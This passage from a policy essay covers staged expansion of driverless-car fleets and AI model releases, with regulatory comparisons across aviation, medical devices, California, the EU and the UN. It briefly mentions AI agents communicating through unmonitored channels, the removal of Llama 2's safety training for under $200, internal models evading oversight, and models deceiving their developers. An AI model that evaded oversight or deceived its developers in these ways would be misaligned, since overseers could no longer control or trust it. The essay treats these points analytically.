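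The initial 10% advantage contributes little to the gap between the two scenarios, because few people own the cars in the early years and by 2035 the cars are already 90% safer. Most of the gap comes from the 20-year head start, so the result depends on the assumption that cars need wide use to improve. If they could improve as quickly in a small fleet, which is implausible according to the study, waiting would do much less harm.

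Waymo's history only partly supports that judgement. With a fleet of fewer than 5,000 cars, it reached an injury-crash rate 82% below that of human drivers, after driving about 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This took more than 15 years but did not require mass deployment. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's record comes from roads it had mapped in advance, so the improvement may not carry over to the rest of the country.

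Waiting also does more harm than it used to, because the cars' advantage over human drivers is now greater than 10%. According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer by June 2026. The cars had only about three such crashes, but an interval that accounts only for chance would still put the reduction at 85% or more. At that rate, a fleet of 50,000 cars driving 2 billion miles a year would prevent about 400 serious crashes a year if every mile replaced one driven by an average human.

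### What the critics say

A regulator could not tell when a car had reached the 10% threshold. The method that requires 5 billion test miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths requires about 22 billion to show a 10% reduction, some eighty times Waymo's total. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that no accepted method existed for telling whether a car had met a safety threshold. This difficulty is one of Koopman and Widen's main objections to relying on net deaths.

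They also object that the model counts total deaths without considering how they are distributed. A fleet could save 1,000 people in cars but kill 100 more pedestrians. Launching cars early, while they still need a lot of improvement, would also put today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. This last objection is strongest against cars that are initially worse than human drivers, which the 10% threshold is meant to exclude.

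*Selling AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) criticises promoters for using such numbers to present driverless cars as the only remedy for road deaths, although better road design and speed management have worked well. Minnesota cut its road deaths by 40% in ten years after adopting that approach. Kalra and Groves's model allows for safer ordinary cars, so the criticism applies mainly to the promoters. Safer human driving still lowers the estimated number of deaths from delaying driverless cars, because each driverless mile then prevents fewer deaths.

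RAND quotes Kalra herself as saying that a public backlash against a single crash could stop the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. By a rough calculation from the two scenarios, the early launch would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash was below 47%. This assumes that a backlash would prevent the early launch from saving any lives, and that a late launch would carry no such risk.

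A backlash seems to fall mostly on the company responsible. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, while its competitor Waymo kept growing. A mass accident might well provoke a wider reaction.

Despite its numbers, *The Enemy of Good* recommends a middle ground between cars that are slightly better than average and cars that are nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, and states that he did not influence the work.

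### Separating average harm from mass harm

The simple rule and the objection to it can both be right if regulators judge average harm and mass harm separately. Average harm is the harm the system does per mile in ordinary use. If the system does less of it than whatever it replaces, a larger fleet is better, and regulators have no reason to demand a lower failure rate just because the fleet has grown.

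Mass harm is harm to many people at once from a single fault. It grows with the fleet even when the average rate of harm stays the same, because a fault shared by every copy does not average out as copies are added. An excellent average record is therefore weak evidence that the risk of mass harm is low.

As the earlier stop-sign example showed, reducing total deaths doesn't make every remaining death acceptable. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman therefore proposes requiring a system to meet a separate threshold for each kind of concern, so that a very good result on one can't make up for failing another. One of those thresholds can be a ceiling on mass harm.

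### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Planners have used such ceilings around chemical plants for decades. Dutch planners consider two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that someone who is always at a given spot will die from an accident at the plant. According to a calculation in TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards*, an extra risk of one in a million a year shortens average life expectancy by about a day. Societal risk is the chance that a single accident will kill many people.

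A limit on societal risk usually has the form

F(D) ≤ C/D^α

where F(D) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill D or more people, C sets the overall level, and α sets how steeply the limit falls. With α equal to 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the limit is neutral about size. *Flood risk evaluation* gives the Dutch values for a single industrial installation as C = 10^(−3) and α = 2. An accident with ten times the deaths must then be a hundred times rarer. The line allows ten deaths or more once in 100,000 years, and a hundred or more once in 10 million.

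*Population Densities Allowed Around Dutch SEVESO Establishments* describes this line as an indicative limit, meaning that Dutch authorities could approve a project above it if they justified the decision. Since 2024, Dutch law has relied mainly on mapped zones around hazardous sites in which authorities must consider the danger to groups of people.

The steep slope is controversial. It makes a death in a hundred-person accident count ten times as much as a death in a ten-person accident, and a government that followed it strictly might spend money on preventing rare disasters when the same money would have saved more lives elsewhere. But a large accident can do harm beyond the deaths it causes, especially if it fills hospital beds and ambulances that other people need.

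To apply the line to a fleet, suppose a shared fault would kill one person for every 500 vehicles before the company could stop it. The table shows how rare the fault would have to be.

| Vehicles | Deaths if the fault strikes | Under the simple rule | Under the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 50,000 | 100 | Once in 1 million years | Once in 10 million years |
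| 500,000 | 1,000 | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1 billion years |

The Dutch planners chose their constant for one plant, so these figures illustrate the method and are not a standard for cars. They also depend on what counts as one installation. If a company treated its 50,000 vehicles as ten separate city fleets, it could apply the limit of once in 100,000 years to each fleet, even though the same fault would affect all ten together. The limit therefore has to cover all the vehicles that share the fault.

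No company could show by testing that a fault occurs less than once in 10 million years. Limiting the number of vehicles that the fault reaches is much easier. If the company updates 5,000 of its 50,000 vehicles first, and reliably detects a bad update before it sends the rest, the worst case falls from 100 deaths to ten. A bad update could then happen a hundred times as often and still stay within the Dutch line.

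The average test and the mass test can still conflict. If the 50,000 vehicles had a death rate 80% below that of human drivers, they would save about 17 lives a year. A shared fault that killed 100 people once in 1,000 years would kill 0.1 people a year on average, yet it would be 10,000 times more frequent than the Dutch line allows. Banning the fleet would cause far more deaths than it prevented. The Dutch practice of allowing justified exceptions seems to suit this case better than an absolute limit, provided the company must first take any reasonable steps that would make the accident smaller.

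### Growing in steps

Staged expansion means growing in steps, with each step allowed only after someone has judged the evidence from the previous one. This limits mass harm early on, when the company knows least. The rule of three shows how much a stage without incidents can establish about the next.

After m miles without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m. If the next stage covers k times as many miles, the number of failures to expect at that bound is

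3/m × km = 3k

After a stage with no failures, the company therefore still can't rule out up to 3k failures in the next one, whatever the value of m. That means up to six failures if it doubles the mileage and up to 30 if it increases the mileage tenfold. The upper limit is somewhat lower for later stages because the company can count all its earlier failure-free miles, as long as they remain relevant.

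| | Doubling at each stage | Tenfold growth at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Failures unexcluded in the second stage | 6 | 30 |
| In the third stage | 4 | 27 |
| In much later stages | About 3 | 27 |
| Chance of a clean second stage, for an assessor with no prior view | 1 in 3 | 1 in 11 |
| Stages needed before a fleet of 50 reaches about 50,000 | 10 | 3 |

These are upper limits, so the real number of failures may be far smaller. Confidence bootstrapping, described earlier, is a more formal version of the same idea.

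Slower growth also delays any safety benefit. If every stage lasts three months, a fleet that grows tenfold at each stage reaches full size in nine months, while one that doubles takes two and a half years. Over those two and a half years, the slower fleet would drive about 3 billion fewer miles. If Waymo's reported crash rates held and every autonomous mile replaced one driven by a human, that would mean roughly 600 additional serious crashes.

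Accepting those 600 crashes to avoid 30 possible failures is hard to justify if each failure is an ordinary crash, but it may be reasonable if each failure could disable thousands of vehicles or kill a hundred people. So a company with a good average record should choose how fast to grow mainly by how much damage a shared fault could do, and can justify growing faster by reducing that damage.

### When to stop

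Before each stage begins, the company should write down what would halt it, because later the company will be tempted to explain each failure away. Part of the rule can be a count of serious failures. If the plan assumes an average of one per stage, four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so a fourth is good evidence that the assumption was wrong.

Some events should stop the expansion sooner. Several copies failing the same way within a few hours suggests a shared fault, even if nobody gets hurt. A failure that returns after a repair suggests that the engineers misunderstood the cause. Under a rule about failures that return after a repair, Waymo would have left the freeways soon after its cars began entering closed lanes again in October 2026.

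A company should also stop expanding if it can no longer monitor or control the system's copies. For example, the queue of unanswered requests for help may be growing, or agents may be communicating through channels nobody monitors. Such problems may cause no measurable harm at the current scale, but they weaken every other safeguard at a larger one.

A company's past mileage becomes less relevant when its product or the product's surroundings change. If the company doubles its fleet while starting to drive on a new kind of road, it will also have trouble telling which change caused a failure. It would learn more by making the changes one at a time.

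### Technologies that are hard to take back

Halting a deployment stage prevents further harm only if the company can also withdraw the systems it has already deployed. According to Collingridge's dilemma, withdrawal gets harder as people learn why it might be needed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct easily and keeping them that way, because better forecasting was unlikely to solve the problem.

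Leaded petrol is an example. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, and refineries and engine makers then designed their products around it. Governments started to phase it out in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

Driverless cars could create similar dependence. Few people would notice if 50 robotaxis were shut down, but shutting down 50,000 that each made 20 trips a day would cancel a million daily trips, many of them by people who had sold their cars or lived where bus service had ended. A regulator would therefore hesitate to order a shutdown even for a serious fault. A city can make a shutdown easier to order by maintaining other transport, licensing more than one operator and making sure it can suspend part of a fleet.

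Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that governing self-driving cars in the public interest depends on improving how society learns about them. Better reporting helps with Collingridge's dilemma because people learn the cars' effects sooner. It doesn't make a city less dependent on the cars, so the city also needs to limit that dependence.

How much a company can reverse also depends on who owns the copies. Waymo can restrict its own fleet in a day, but a manufacturer that has sold its cars may need the owners' cooperation even for over-the-air updates. A recall that requires a garage visit never reaches every car.

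Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Users can run copies privately, alter them and pass them on. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models, Llama 2-Chat 13B, for less than $200. Sharing weights with selected people can have the same result as publishing them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly online.

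Open weights let outside researchers examine a model in ways that its developer may not allow on its own servers, and they let users keep the system if the developer fails or sends out a bad update. Publishing a model no more capable than those already available also adds little danger. But the argument for staged expansion no longer applies after publication, because deployment then has no size limit and nobody can halt it. The developer can still gather evidence beforehand by running the model as a service, expanding it in stages, and then publish the weights only if that record is good.

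### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The best-known early staged release of an AI model involved open weights. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI staggered the release to give researchers time to study possible misuse and how to detect it.

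The stages did produce some information. Outside partners found that readers rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weak reassurance because people were running the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them. Two computer-science graduates had also trained and released their own full-size copy in August, so OpenAI's restraint did not keep such a model out of circulation for long.

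OpenAI ran the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and admitted users gradually from a waiting list, so it could see what they were doing and cut them off if necessary. In 2022 it reported that it had stopped hundreds of users who misused the model, some in ways it had not anticipated, such as writing spam for dubious medical products.

OpenAI limited both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could do with it. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company gave access to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September 2026 and planned to extend it to other paying customers, but not to people on the free or cheapest plans. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the public version refuses advanced tasks such as writing working attacks on software flaws. OpenAI planned to relax those limits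 gradually for vetted defenders.

The restrictions have a clear purpose, since OpenAI had rated Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. It is less clear what OpenAI meant to learn from the early stages. Gulf News and Standart report no result that OpenAI needed from the first customers before it admitted the next group, and OpenAI had expected the wider release to follow within days. NewsBricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived* reports that subscribers were still waiting the following week, with no firm date. The delay might mean that OpenAI was studying the early results, or just that it was not ready to serve more people.

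A few days with a small group could reveal common malfunctions, but not rare ones. If the first group sent a million requests without a serious failure and the next sent a billion, as many as 3,000 failures would still be plausible under the 3k rule. The most important difference between the early and later customers was that the early ones were professional defenders, who have little reason to use the model for crime. A clean record among them is therefore almost no evidence of what criminals would try.

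OpenAI can at least stop or change Astra at any time, which it could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. To get more from each stage, OpenAI could publish in advance which failures it is looking for, how many requests the stage will cover and what result would delay the next stage. Outsiders could then tell whether a stage had produced evidence or had only spread out the launch.

### The pull of competition

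Companies have strong reasons to take larger steps than the evidence supports. A company that doubles its fleet while a rival grows tenfold may lose the market before its more careful record can help it compete. Customers also press companies to move quickly. NewsBricks reports that OpenAI's highest-paying subscribers, who usually get new models at launch, complained about the wait for Astra, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to get it to everyone as quickly as possible. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also announced that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, which gave Anthropic a reason to respond.

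Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* describes a proposal, backed by Waymo, Tesla and others, that would let a manufacturer deploy 90,000 vehicles exempt from certain federal standards, up from 2,500. If a company made that jump in one step, with the same mileage per vehicle, a first stage without failures would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate that would produce up to 108 failures in the second. The proposal would also let companies earn money from passengers and freight during testing, so they would lose revenue whenever they paused a test.

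Supporters of the proposal also cite competition from China, whose companies already lead in driverless miles and fleet size, according to the US Chamber of Commerce. That may be a good reason to remove delays that produce no evidence, but it doesn't make an untested update any safer. The argument is stronger for AI models with dangerous cyber abilities, because people anywhere can use a rival's model to attack computers in a country that chose to wait. Even then, it is a better argument for giving defenders early access than for releasing a model quickly to everyone.

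Competition can also reward caution. Cruise lost its business after one crash and its handling of the aftermath, while Waymo uses its safety record to win over cities and passengers. This incentive works best for failures that the public can see and trace to one company. It is much weaker for a rare shared fault, because a company that ignores the danger may grow for years before anything happens, while a careful rival spends more on safety without any visible benefit.

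## How the law separates trials from deployment

The law has no general test for when a trial has ended. Lawmakers rely on six markers: how many units run, where they run, whether customers pay, whether a person supervises, whether the people exposed have agreed, and whether the maker has sold the product. Limiting the number of units reduces exposure and the harm that a fault shared by all of them can cause. Limiting the place keeps a system in conditions its designers have studied. A supervisor stops some errors from causing harm. Consent makes exposing people fairer but not safer. A sale usually leaves the designer with less control. Payment has little to do with danger, but regulators can check it easily, and a company that earns fares has a reason to keep operating.

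The same system can count as being in a trial under one legal criterion and as deployed under another, so the choice of criterion determines which risks the law controls.

### Aircraft and medical devices

In the United States, a new aircraft design first flies under an experimental certificate, which the FAA issues for purposes such as research. The aircraft may not carry people or goods for hire, and it must normally avoid densely populated areas. The pilot must tell anyone on board that it is experimental.

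Routine aircraft production requires further approvals. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building copies that match it, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. An airline needs another certificate to carry paying passengers. Production approval matters because a factory can build a good design badly. Software doesn't have this problem because copies match the original automatically.

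None of these certificates limits the number of copies. The safety target accounts for scale, because FAA guidance accepts a type of catastrophic failure only if it is not expected to happen in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of one type. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's projected Boeing 737 MAX fleet would fly roughly 430 to 650 million hours in total, so a failure with a rate of one per billion hours would probably never happen. The target works only if the maker recognises which failures are catastrophic. Boeing had given unwanted MCAS movement a lower rating, which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

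Medical regulators put more weight on consent. Before a US company can sell a high-risk device, it usually tests the device on patients under an investigational exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An ethics board reviews the study, patients give informed consent, and only named investigators may use the device. The company may not advertise the device as safe or effective and may charge only enough to recover its costs. An early feasibility study generally starts with fewer than ten patients. Larger studies follow, and the FDA then decides whether the company can market the device.

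In both fields, a product that resembles an earlier one can avoid much of this scrutiny. Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to the original 737 design of the 1960s. In 2005 the FDA cleared an all-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, because it was similar enough to existing devices. DePuy recalled its hips of this kind in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. By then, British data showed that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Removing the hips already implanted required more surgery.

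### California's three permits

California has the most detailed state rules for driverless vehicles, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote them in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles for each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The state had not previously allowed autonomous heavy trucks on its roads.

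California DMV (2017) used "deployment" to mean operation by members of the public, but California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now applies the word to any operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a definition of testing as driving to assess, demonstrate and validate the system's capabilities. The line between testing and deployment therefore depends partly on a company's purpose, which is hard to observe. Payment is easier to check, and under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, members of the public may ride in a test vehicle only if they pay nothing and the manufacturer receives no compensation.

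A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses passenger services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) lists the commission's four permits, one for each combination of whether the car has a safety driver and whether the company can charge fares. A robotaxi company needs approval from both agencies.

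To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer must submit a description of its safety case covering hardware and software faults, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may consult outside experts. It must then be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington notes that the rules do not define this term.

A company with a permit has to apply again before it changes the level of automation, adds a new type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, expands to a new area, removes a stated restriction such as one on weather, introduces a new vehicle model, or adds new days or hours of operation. For ordinary vehicles, the application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. That is very little testing for a move onto freeways. If a certain kind of lane closure appears once in 20,000 freeway miles, as in the earlier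 example, the cars would encounter about one during the test.

Fleet growth is not on the list, so a company that goes from 100 cars to 1,000 on the same roads at the same hours does not have to apply again, though its safety case may state the expected fleet size. The permit also has no expiry date. According to SFCTA, driverless-car companies in San Francisco provided 3,576 trips in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024, a 112-fold increase.

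The public used to get less information about deployed vehicles than about those in testing. Companies had to report mileage to the DMV when they drove under a testing permit, but not under a deployment permit. Reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo had moved more of its driving into deployment. The 2026 rules require companies to report data on mileage, stranded vehicles and hard braking.

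A company does not need California's approval to enlarge its fleet, but the state can now shrink one after something goes wrong. If a full suspension seems excessive, the California DMV can cut the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or require a person on board. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard, meaning a condition so likely to cause severe injury that waiting for an investigation would be unsafe. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The DMV issued an immediate restriction of this kind in November against Waymo's freeway driving. CBS News reports that the order will stand until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

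Two of the new duties become harder to meet as a fleet grows. Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and a company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid a closed area within two minutes of an official's message. A company with too few staff for its fleet fails the standard, so the DMV doesn't have to calculate how many a larger fleet needs.

Other states require much less. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared nine states and the District of Columbia in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification and reports. California, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit. Ahsan and colleagues also put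 Pennsylvania in the permit group, although their detailed comparison describes its system as self-certification. Texas added its permit requirement only in September 2025, as driverless traffic grew.

### The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles

Federal vehicle standards deal mainly with hardware, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. No federal standard sets how well driving software must perform. NHTSA can exempt a vehicle from rules that assume a human driver, such as those for mirrors or controls, but a manufacturer can usually produce only 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12-month period.

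Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA exempted it for demonstrations in August 2025, and the company gave free rides in Las Vegas while it sought a wider exemption for a commercial service. NHTSA granted that exemption in July 2026.

The limit is a poor control on the risks of scale because it applies only to unconventional hardware. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and meet the existing standards, so Waymo can run as many as state law allows. A federal cap could therefore apply to one vehicle but not to another running the same software. The limit also applies to yearly production, so a manufacturer that kept renewing its exemption could have 12,500 vehicles after five years.

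A cap of 2,500 vehicles still keeps exposure fairly small. At 40,000 miles a year each, they would drive 100 million miles, a distance over which crashes involving human drivers would kill about one person. The 90,000 vehicles in the proposal before Congress would drive 3.6 billion miles, over which such crashes would kill about 39 people. But the cap doesn't ensure that anyone studies the first 2,500 vehicles before the next 2,500 arrive.

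NHTSA is also trying to modernise its vehicle standards and exemptions. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the White House's regulatory review office received a proposed rule from the agency on 6 May as part of that effort.

### Approval under UN and EU rules

In many countries, an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells it. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted regulations on automated driving. Authorities examine how the manufacturer manages safety, assess its safety case and test the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles in service and report serious events and new risks.

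This in-service monitoring is needed because much remains unknown at approval. It is better than a mileage threshold for detecting rare failures, because evidence keeps accumulating after the first sale. But the regulations do not limit how fast a manufacturer can expand while that evidence comes in, so countries that want a limit have to add their own.

The EU's 2022 rules limited approval of fully automated vehicles to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. In March 2025 the European Commission announced that it would open approval to unlimited numbers in steps, starting with automated parking. Parking is a sensible start because the cars move slowly in a confined space, but many cars could still share a software fault. Member states also decide where fully automated vehicles may operate, so type approval alone doesn't allow a vehicle on every street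 in the EU.

### AI before and after release

The EU AI Act leaves most rules for vehicles and aircraft to separate laws. For other systems, most of its duties begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. A free product counts as on the market if a company supplies it commercially. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a system is on the market or in service, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions.

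A company that wants to test certain high-risk systems on real people, such as software that ranks job applicants, must submit a plan to the authorities. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The act doesn't cap the number of participants. The reversibility requirement limits harm even if a test becomes large, but a company cannot reverse everything, and an applicant who misses a job because of a faulty ranking may not get another chance at it.

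Companies can also test in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises development for a limited time under an agreed plan. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the act, but it still has to pay for harm it causes.

An amendment in July 2026 delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, a company can release many such systems without meeting the duties that will apply to finished products but not to test versions.

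Separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, which can be well before release.

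The act also lets the Commission consider how many people use a smaller model when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. This is one of the few parts of AI law where wide use can itself bring extra duties.

Internal use is harder to classify. The act's preamble suggests that a company has not placed a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. That could leave out a model that writes code and runs experiments inside the laboratory that built it.

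California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use of AI models as well as their release. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, usually every three months, and report on the model itself when they release it.

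SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition fits the risk of mass harm described earlier, but the law mostly requires disclosure, so a company can start using a model internally without the state's approval. Some reporting duties also apply only after harm has occurred. For example, under one heading, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face caused neither, though another heading, on models that deceive their developers, might cover similar behaviour.

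The table shows how differently these regimes use the six markers.

| Regime | Units | Place | Payment | Supervisor | Consent or notice | Sale or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US experimental aircraft | One certificate each | Normally away from dense areas | No carriage for hire | A pilot | People on board are told | Routine sale needs design approval |
| US investigational medical device | Set by the study plan | Study sites | Cost recovery only | Named investigators | Patients' informed consent | After clearance or approval |
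| California vehicle testing | No fixed cap | Within the operating domain | No fares | In the car, later remote | None from other road users | Needs a deployment permit |
| US vehicle exemption | 2,500 a year | No general limit | Allowed | Not required | Label on the vehicle | Allowed |
| EU small series (2022 rules) | 1,500 cars per type a year | Areas chosen by member states | Allowed | Depends on the system | None from other road users | After approval |
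| UN rules of June 2026 | No cap | Within the operating domain | Not covered | Depends on the system | None from other road users | After approval |
| EU AI Act, real-world tests | No cap, but a time limit | Set by the test plan | Not decisive | Qualified staff | Informed consent, with exceptions | Main duties start here |
| California SB 53 | No cap | No limit | Not decisive | Not required | None | Report due; internal use also covered |

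### Where the boundary fails

A robotaxi service can charge fares while staff still supervise the cars. In November 2021, Beijing let Baidu and Pony.ai, another robotaxi company, charge passengers in what it called a pilot, with staff still in the cars. In June 2025, Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin with a small number of cars, open to invited riders, with an employee in the front passenger seat. It resembled a trial in these respects, but each rider paid $4.20, and Texas did not yet require a permit. A rule based on payment would have treated this service as more mature than a free one with hundreds of unsupervised cars. California avoids this problem better by licensing companies separately to charge fares and to remove the driver.

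Companies can also use ordinary customers as testers. Tesla began giving owners a beta version of its Full Self-Driving software in 2020. Because the driver had to supervise, Tesla classed it as driver assistance, and California's testing rules, which require permits and trained drivers, did not apply. In February 2023, Tesla recalled the software in 362,758 vehicles, partly because it could roll through stop signs. That was far more vehicles than any company had under a testing permit.

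The California DMV's 2026 definition may narrow this gap. It refers to vehicles "designed with the goal" of driving themselves, and the department can consider demonstrations and media reports instead of relying on the manufacturer's label. But the definition also requires that the vehicle can operate without active human control or monitoring, so companies will probably dispute how it applies to unfinished systems.

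AI companies have used trial labels on an even larger scale. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. The label was partly accurate because OpenAI was learning from the users. But judged by how many people used it, where they used it and how they were supervised, ChatGPT was already a mass deployment.

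Updates raise a different problem, because the public soon uses a newer version than the one an authority approved. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs, but requiring it for none would let a company replace most of an approved system piece by piece. Aviation rules classify design changes as minor or major according to their effect on safety. California requires a new application for any of its seven operational changes, but not for an update alone. Manufacturers there must promise to make the updates that safety requires, and a privately owned car may not drive itself until it has installed them.

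The FDA lets the maker of an AI-based device submit a plan for future changes with its original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again, provided it tests them as agreed. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for planned changes to systems that keep learning. This approach works well for changes a designer can describe in advance. It helps less when a routine-looking update contains an unexpected fault, as CrowdStrike's did.

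The last failure is one of timing, as many laws apply only once a company sells or releases something. A 2015 US law lets established carmakers drive any number of vehicles that do not meet federal standards on public roads, if they use them only for testing and do not sell them afterwards. Such a car is just as dangerous to a pedestrian whether or not anyone ever buys it. State permits cover part of this gap for driverless cars. For AI models, the incidents during testing in 2026 showed that the danger can start before there is a product, and most of the duties the EU imposes would begin too late to control it.

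### Permits that depend on fleet size

Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman favour permit requirements that rise with fleet size. They advised SFCTA on the most detailed version, a framework its board approved in September 2025. The framework has no legal force because California cities have little control over driverless cars. The table's caps for a city of 800,000 people are based on the framework's limits per 250,000 residents and would apply to each company separately.

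| Stage | Vehicles per 250,000 residents | City of 800,000 | Miles needed first | Other main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | 320 | None | No public passengers |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | 160 | 2 million with a driver | Evenings, quieter areas, 25 mph, no fares |
| Commercial, stage 1 | 100 | 320 | 1 million driverless | As in the pilot, but with fares |
| Commercial, stage 2 | 500 | 1,600 | 2 million driverless | Midday and evenings, 35 mph, not the urban core |
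| Commercial, stage 3 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 5 million driverless | Only the fleet cap |

The framework halves the permitted fleet when the safety driver leaves, which makes sense because more of the software's errors will then cause harm. It also requires far more evidence than the state does. In comments on the DMV's draft rules, SFCTA (2025) called for at least a million miles under one permit before a company could advance to the next, but the DMV settled on 50,000.

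To advance, a company would also have to meet standards for crashes, blocked emergency workers, unplanned stops and cars that staff have to retrieve. The crash standards are too uncertain to work as automatic tests. The provisional limit is 75 injuries per 100 million miles, so a single injury in the first million driverless miles would exceed it. If injuries happened independently, cars that exactly met the standard would have a 53% chance of failing over that distance, while cars twice as dangerous would have a 22% chance of passing. Over 5 million miles, cars twice as dangerous would pass only about 6% of the time, but cars that exactly met the standard would still fail about half the time.

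The choice of human benchmark also matters. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is far below its own estimate for human drivers but only just within SFCTA's provisional limit, which comes from national figures. SFCTA acknowledges that people underreport crashes and that the final standards would need local data. It describes the framework as a way to limit the public's exposure, not as statistical proof of safety, and would let the regulator consider fault before acting. With those qualifications, SFCTA's crash figures are reasonable warning signs.

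The fleet caps address a danger that crash rates don't measure, since fewer cars in a city means fewer that can block its streets at once. But the performance standards are still averages. In the last stage, a company could have up to 13 unplanned stops of more than 15 minutes per million miles. A blackout that stopped 500 of its cars for that long would use up the allowance for 38 million miles, but a company that drove enough miles with few other long stops could still pass. A separate limit on how many cars may be stranded at the same time would close this gap.

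If a cap applies to each company in each city, three companies could together run three times the capped number in one city, and a bad update could still hit one company's cars in twenty cities on the same day. A city needs a limit on the total number of vehicles that can block its streets, but only a national regulator is well placed to limit how many vehicles receive an untested update at once.

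A better permit would tie its hardest requirements to what changes as a fleet grows. Before a company expanded from 300 cars to 1,500, it could be required to show in a drill that its staff can handle requests from the whole fleet, that its cars can pull over when no one answers, and that it releases updates in stages. These checks would take days or weeks, so they would delay the benefits of safer cars much less than waiting for millions of extra miles.

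### The industry's objections

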